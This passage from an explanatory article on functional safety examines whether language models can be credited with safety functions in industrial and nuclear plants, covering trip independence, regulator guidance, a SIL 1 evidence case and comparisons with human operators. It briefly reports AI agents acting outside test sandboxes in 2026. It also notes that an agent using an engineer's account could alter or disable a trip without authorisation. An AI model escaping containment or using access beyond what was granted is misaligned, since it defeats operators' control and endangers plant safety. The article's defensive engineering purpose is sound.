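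### Keeping the trip independent of the model

Every calculation for a model used for control or advice depends on the trip still working when the model fails. IEC requires a control system that does not meet IEC 61511 to be separate from the trip and independent enough not to compromise it. According to an IEC note, independence is adequate when neither a failure of the non-safety functions nor programming access to their software can cause a dangerous failure of the safety function.

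The simplest arrangement for the vessel is a trip with its own transmitters, controller and inlet valve. Plants may share devices if they can show that a failure of the control system does not compromise the trip, but sharing is risky. Suppose the model and the trip read the same transmitters, and 1 per cent of the model's two overpressures a year happen because the readings are too low. The trip doesn't react to these, so 0.02 overpressures a year go unstopped, which is 40 times the tolerable rate. A better model would not help, because it would receive the same wrong readings.

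If a safety system also carries out non-safety functions, IEC requires all hardware and software that could negatively affect a safety function to meet the requirements for the highest SIL involved. A model running on the trip's own computer would therefore have to meet those requirements unless the company could show that the model cannot disturb the trip, for example by using up memory or processing time.

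The trip may send information to the model, such as its readings and the position of the inlet valve, but the model should not be able to change the trip's pressure limit, switch the trip off for maintenance or load a new program into its controller. An agent that can use an engineer's computer may be able to do all three through the engineer's account, even if nobody decided to allow it. HSE lists other links between systems, including shared power supplies, rooms, cable routes, maintenance procedures and staff, so a company should not use the same model to plan the maintenance of both the control system and the trip.

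Usage level D has the strictest condition, because the model must have no effect on the safety function. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives the example of separation through a sandbox or a hypervisor, which are software barriers that confine a program to a limited part of a computer. In 2026 AI agents acted outside their test sandboxes, so a company that claims level D needs evidence that its barrier holds against an agent that can issue unexpected commands. A network link that physically carries data only from the trip to the model is easier to justify because the separation doesn't depend on software.

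A model that runs the outlet valve does not qualify for level D, even with perfect segregation, because it would still change the demand rate on the trip by changing the pressure in the vessel. A model that summarises old maintenance reports can qualify, but only while nobody uses its summaries to decide which of the trip's transmitters to test.

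## Could a model ever be credited with a safety function?

Regulators who have written about AI in industrial plants advise against giving a language model a safety function today, but do not rule out methods that might make this acceptable. Engineers disagree about the longer term. Some see no way to credit a general-purpose model, and some would accept a narrow model at SIL 1 under strict conditions. Others reply that safety analyses already credit human operators, even though nobody can inspect their minds either.

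### The case against any credit

The argument has four premises:

1. A component earns credit under IEC 61508 only if it meets a target failure probability and its developers have taken enough care against systematic faults.
2. Showing that care requires a specification that engineers can trace through the design.
3. A general-purpose model has no such specification.
4. Nobody has a recognised substitute for one.

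Anyone who claims a SIL has to accept the first premise, and the second follows from the techniques in the standard's software tables. The fullest defence of the third is in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the British safety consultancy Adelard for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator. Adelard warns that the training data, which stand in for a specification, may not match what the designers intended. It adds that if somebody could state the right behaviour for every possible input, a conventional program could probably do the job.

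A task with a complete specification doesn't need a model, but a task without one can still be tested, because a tester can know the right answer to a test case even when no program could work it out from the inputs. Suppose residue plugs the vessel's transmitters, so that they read too low during an overpressure. The tester knows the true pressure from the simulator, but the model gets only the readings and the log, and no simple rule recovers the pressure from those. A model could therefore be both useful and testable here. The missing specification remains an obstacle to systematic capability, but testers can still measure a failure rate.

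British nuclear companies have to justify safety software by showing that its development was excellent and by arranging independent checks of the finished system. Adelard expects both to be difficult for AI, because developers have no settled good practice to follow and an independent assessor can do little with a trained model except feed it inputs and look at the outputs.

The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States (CNSC, ONR and NRC) are equally doubtful about the number. Their *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) states that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component" within a system. It concludes that a system's integrity may have to come from its architecture, for instance from conventional limits on what the AI component can do. Read literally, the statement conflicts with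 the zero-failure rule, but that rule holds only if the tests resemble real use, which nobody can yet show for a model that reads free text.

Adelard also objects that testers cannot infer how a model behaves between tested cases. This defeats an argument from test coverage, but it is a weaker objection to random sampling, which does not require that inference. Like ISO/IEC TR 5469, Adelard accepts treating an AI component's failures as random, which helps the case for using statistical evidence.

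The fourth premise may stop being true. ISO and IEC knew of no suitable methods for class III components in 2024, but the three nuclear regulators expect that designers may in time develop ways to verify AI whose failure would have serious consequences. The four premises therefore support the conclusion that a model cannot be credited with a safety function under the present rules, but not that it never could be.

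### What the authorities advise

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) states that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, meaning the computers that control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies, from seven countries in all. It defines safety as functional safety, so the advice applies to a trip like the vessel's.

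CISA and its partners give two reasons. AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone, and it can fabricate plausible but false information. Both reasons concern performance, which can improve, as Claude Opus 5.5's lack of errors on Yang and Wang's designs suggests. Even if errors became very rare, the specification would still be missing. The guidance is voluntary and does not change any legal duty, so a plant owner who ignored it would still have to satisfy the regulator and the standard.

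ONR wrote in 2024 that credible claims about safety and security require explainability and transparency. Applied strictly to every component, that principle would exclude any large neural network. ONR's later work suggests a looser reading, in which the company must be able to explain how the whole system stays safe even if nobody can explain one part of it.

### What assessors have credited so far

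ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes the regulator's seven-month project with other regulators, nuclear companies and AI experts. A regulatory sandbox lets companies discuss a new technology with regulators before they ask for permission to use it. The project examined two uses of computer vision, both based on networks that learn one task from labelled examples and then stop learning. ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposed approaches would conflict with existing regulation.

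The finding is not a formal regulatory position, and each use would still need its own assessment once it had been designed in detail. In some of the uses, machine learning was not a significant part of the overall concept. ONR also acknowledges that nuclear plants have few AI systems in operation, especially in support of safety-related functions, and that researchers have not found suitable ways to assure AI whose failure has significant consequences. However, it sees signs that a suitable architecture may make some systems containing AI safe enough.

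Other regulators are practising on mock safety cases. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency project in which participants worked through one for AI that monitors nuclear plants in real time.

According to CISA, some industrial controllers already run small trained models, for example to detect anomalies or help maintain a known safe state, but this doesn't show that the models have been credited with a safety function. A claim that "AI" has been certified for safety may also refer to a system without machine learning. CISA counts automatic ladder logic and some conventional safety systems as AI, and conventional safety controllers have had SIL certificates for years. A buyer who sees a certificate therefore needs to know which element the assessor examined.

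| Case | What it covers | Credit for a trained network's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's TensorRT | The program that runs a finished network | None |
| Safety computer that hosts AI software | Hardware, under the draft third edition of IEC 61508 | None |
| ONR's two computer-vision uses | Whether the concepts fit existing regulation | None; each needs its own assessment |
| Nuclear Energy Agency exercise | A mock safety case for plant monitoring | None; nobody was seeking approval |
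| Warehouse robot in ISO/IEC TR 5469 | A worked example at usage level A1 | A route to credit on paper, without a SIL |

None of these cases gives a language model any credit. The robot is the closest to a precedent for a trained network, but it is an example in a guidance document, not a certified product.

### A narrow model at SIL 1

Supporters of the second position accept most of the case against general-purpose models and propose a narrower use. The operator would keep a frozen copy of a model, limit it to one decision and a bounded set of inputs, and surround it with conventional code. Such a component might fit class II, for which ISO and IEC are writing requirements. The function would act at most once a year, and its target would be SIL 1, the lowest level.

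ONR's experience supports narrowing the model's task. It found that a network with one supervised task can be easier to validate than a generative model with many purposes, because a person can check whether a radiograph shows the defect the network reported. Khlaaf's call for a defined operating envelope also supports this, but she rejects failure rates for software, and this position relies on a failure rate.

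Suppose the vessel has a relief valve credited with reducing risk by a factor of 10, so the vessel's trip needs a PFD of 0.05. Redundant sensors and valves account for about 0.002 of that, leaving about 0.048 for the logic. The model receives the pressure curve and the six-field log form described earlier. An assessor would need roughly the following evidence.

| Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|
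| The model rarely misses the kinds of overpressure tested | 3,000 new simulated overpressures without a miss |
| The tests left out few real kinds | About 63 real overpressures from similar vessels, none of a kind the tests left out |
| The tested model is the one in service | A frozen copy on fixed hardware and software, with new tests after any change |
| The inputs stay within bounds | Conventional code checks every field and closes the inlet if one is invalid |
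| A late, missing or unclear answer is safe | The same code closes the inlet |
| Developers took enough care for SIL 1 | Written requirements, documented training data and an independent assessor |
| The relief valve doesn't fail for the same reason | An analysis of shared causes, such as residue that blocks the valve and the sensors |

About 61 tests without a failure would be enough to support a failure probability of 0.048 if the tests perfectly matched real use. The larger campaign leaves part of the allowance for kinds of overpressure that nobody thought of. By the same reasoning as for the SIL 2 trip, those kinds could make up about 4.7 per cent of real overpressures before the logic exceeded its allowance. Ruling out a larger share takes about 63 real cases (3/0.047), compared with about 1,360 for the SIL 2 trip.

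A company with a hundred such vessels would see 63 overpressures in a little over six years. Records of past incidents at similar plants would also count, provided they describe what happened. The gap between tests and real use, which was nearly impossible to close for the SIL 2 trip, is therefore manageable at SIL 1.

The conventional code can also bias the decision towards safety. Adelard notes that designers can tune many systems towards the safer outcome, for example by making a facial recognition system at a gate more likely to refuse entry. An operator with its own copy of a model can read the probability of each answer and have the code close the inlet unless "leave open" reaches, say, 90 per cent. In the earlier example of three log entries, the model gave "leave open" probabilities of 1, 48 and 51 per cent, so this rule would have closed the inlet every time. The rule causes more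 needless shutdowns, and it does not help when the model gives a wrong answer a high probability.

CISA recommends thresholds at which a plant returns to non-AI systems, and ONR suggests that extra protective measures may be appropriate until a company understands the risks of a new AI system. Both could mean keeping the vessel's conventional trip in service during the model's first years. The trip would be credited with the safety function while the model built up an operating record.

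Several objections remain, and they limit how often this route would be worth taking.

- The narrowing that makes the model assessable also makes it easier to replace with a conventional program.
- The model adds creditable protection only against events that the conventional back-up misses, such as those with plugged transmitters.
- The vessel needs a factor of 20 here, so the whole campaign would buy about twice what the company could claim for a separate control system with no SIL.

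These objections seem to limit the position to tasks where the danger shows up only in images, sounds or vibration, which a conventional program handles badly. A plant with a working pressure trip would have little reason to replace it. The tasks that remain usually call for a small specialised network rather than a language model.

The position also depends on unfinished rules. Even if a company collected every item in the table, an assessor could still put the model in class III, because narrowing its inputs does not make its parameters readable or document its original training. ISO/IEC TS 22440 may settle how much of that an assessor should overlook. Until then, SIL 1 for a language model with narrowed inputs is a reasonable research aim, but a company shouldn't rely on it when designing a plant.

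### Operators nobody can inspect

In February 2025, an engineer on a system safety mailing list objected that no prescribed measures exist for the safety integrity of a language model, and that its behaviour is a mystery even to its creators. Derek Jones, a specialist in software engineering evidence, replied to each point, "The same can be said about humans." He gave the same answer when the engineer asked who would want such a component steering a car towards oncoming traffic (Jones, 2025, *Road to Damascus moment in Functional safety engineering*).

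Safety analyses credit an operator with responding to an alarm, typically with a failure probability of 0.1, even though nobody can specify an operator's mind or trace a requirement to a part of it. The argument is that opacity alone can't justify refusing a model the same credit if tests show that it fails no more often.

The comparison depends on where the human figures come from. Analysts use standard values, such as this one from the Health and Safety Executive, or methods that adjust a basic rate to the circumstances. One of these methods is HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which the British ergonomist Jeremy Williams introduced in the 1980s. The analyst picks a generic task with a basic error probability and then multiplies it for each condition that makes errors likelier. For a condition with a maximum multiplier *m*, of which the analyst judges a proportion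 *a* to be present, the factor is

(*m* − 1) × *a* + 1

For an operator who has to close the vessel's inlet after an alarm, HEART could treat the task as moving a system to a new state by following a procedure, with some checking, which has a basic error probability of 0.003. A shortage of time can multiply this by up to 11, and inexperience by up to 3.

| Situation | Calculation | Failure probability |
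|---|---|---|
| Enough time, experienced operator | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| Time somewhat short (*a* = 0.4), some inexperience (*a* = 0.5) | 0.003 × 5 × 2 | 3% |
| Very little time (*a* = 1), new operator (*a* = 1) | 0.003 × 11 × 3 | 10% |

THERP, an older American method for nuclear plants, bases the chance of a missed diagnosis mainly on the time available. Its basic curve gives a probability of about 0.1 when a control-room crew has ten minutes and about 0.01 when it has twenty.

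These numbers rest on laboratory studies, operating experience and a good deal of judgement. Two analysts can choose different generic tasks or proportions for the same alarm and get quite different answers. If a model had responded correctly to 3,000 simulated alarms, its figure would rest on more direct evidence than most operators' figures do. Jones is right on this point, and an assessor who accepts 0.1 for an operator but demands a complete specification from a model needs a further reason.

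But the comparison supports only modest credit. A failure probability of 0.1 is at the bottom of the SIL scale, so treating a model like an operator would give it about the same credit as an ordinary control system. The argument doesn't justify using a model in a SIL 2 trip, because no plant would trust an operator alone with that either.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A person can be held responsible and a model cannot, but this common argument is a weak reason to give a human more credit than a model with the same measured failure rate. Responsibility may encourage an operator to take care, but it doesn't lower the failure probability by a known amount. Accountability determines who must justify the system and pay for an accident. ONR states that legal accountability stays with the company that runs the site, even if it passes some governance tasks to suppliers, and CISA holds that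 humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. Adelard observes that companies often put a person in the loop as a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for AI errors they can't readily detect.

A better reply is that an operator has independent ways to check the plant. An operator can hear a relief valve lift, telephone a technician or walk to the vessel and read a gauge. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against their own senses and separate instruments, such as vibration or temperature sensors. A model in the trip function has only the readings and log that the plant sends it, so if those are wrong in a consistent way, it has nothing to check them against. Operators lose some of this advantage when they sit in a distant control room and look at the same screen, and most of it if they follow the model's advice.

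Copies of one model also fail together. The three nuclear regulators warn of common cause failures when several reactor sites use the same AI system. Suppose a regional power failure raises the pressure in 20 vessels at different plants, and the response fails with probability 0.1 in each. If 20 operators fail independently, an average of two will miss the alarm, and the chance that all 20 do is 10⁻²⁰. If 20 copies of one model see nearly the same readings and either all succeed or all fail, the average is still two unprotected vessels, but all 20 go unprotected in one such event out of ten.

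For the owner of a single vessel, the PFD is the same in both cases, so the usual calculation does not show the difference. The difference matters a great deal to a regulator responsible for all 20 plants, or to a community near several of them. Operators are not fully independent either, since they share training courses and written procedures, but their attention rarely lapses at the same time. One advantage of copies is that a near miss at one plant reveals a weakness at all of them.

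The most convincing reply is that people's limits are known. According to CNSC, ONR and NRC, decades of experience have established what people can do and where they are vulnerable, and existing rules cover how nuclear workers are trained, certified and monitored. HEART's multipliers quantify some of that knowledge. An analyst who learns that an alarm will leave two minutes for a response knows roughly how much the failure probability rises.

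Nobody has a comparable table for language models. In Yang and Wang's tests, changing the form of the question raised Opus 5's error rate from zero to about half, and no analyst could have predicted that from the description of the task. Researchers could try to measure such multipliers for conditions like longer logs, contradictory entries or faulty sensors. The table would need checking for each new version, whereas human abilities change slowly enough for figures from the 1980s to remain in use. A plant could avoid this problem by running the same version for as long as it relied on the table.

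Whether to credit a model also depends on the alternatives. Society credits drivers and control-room operators partly because, for many tasks, it has had nothing better. The nuclear regulators reason the same way about a sealed glove box, where workers handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. If a robot with AI took over, the small risk that it might damage the box could be negligible compared with the reduction in workers' radiation dose. For the vessel's trip, the alternative to the model is a controller with a PFD of 0.44 × 10⁻³ rather than a person, and the regulators advise using the simplest technology that can do the job.
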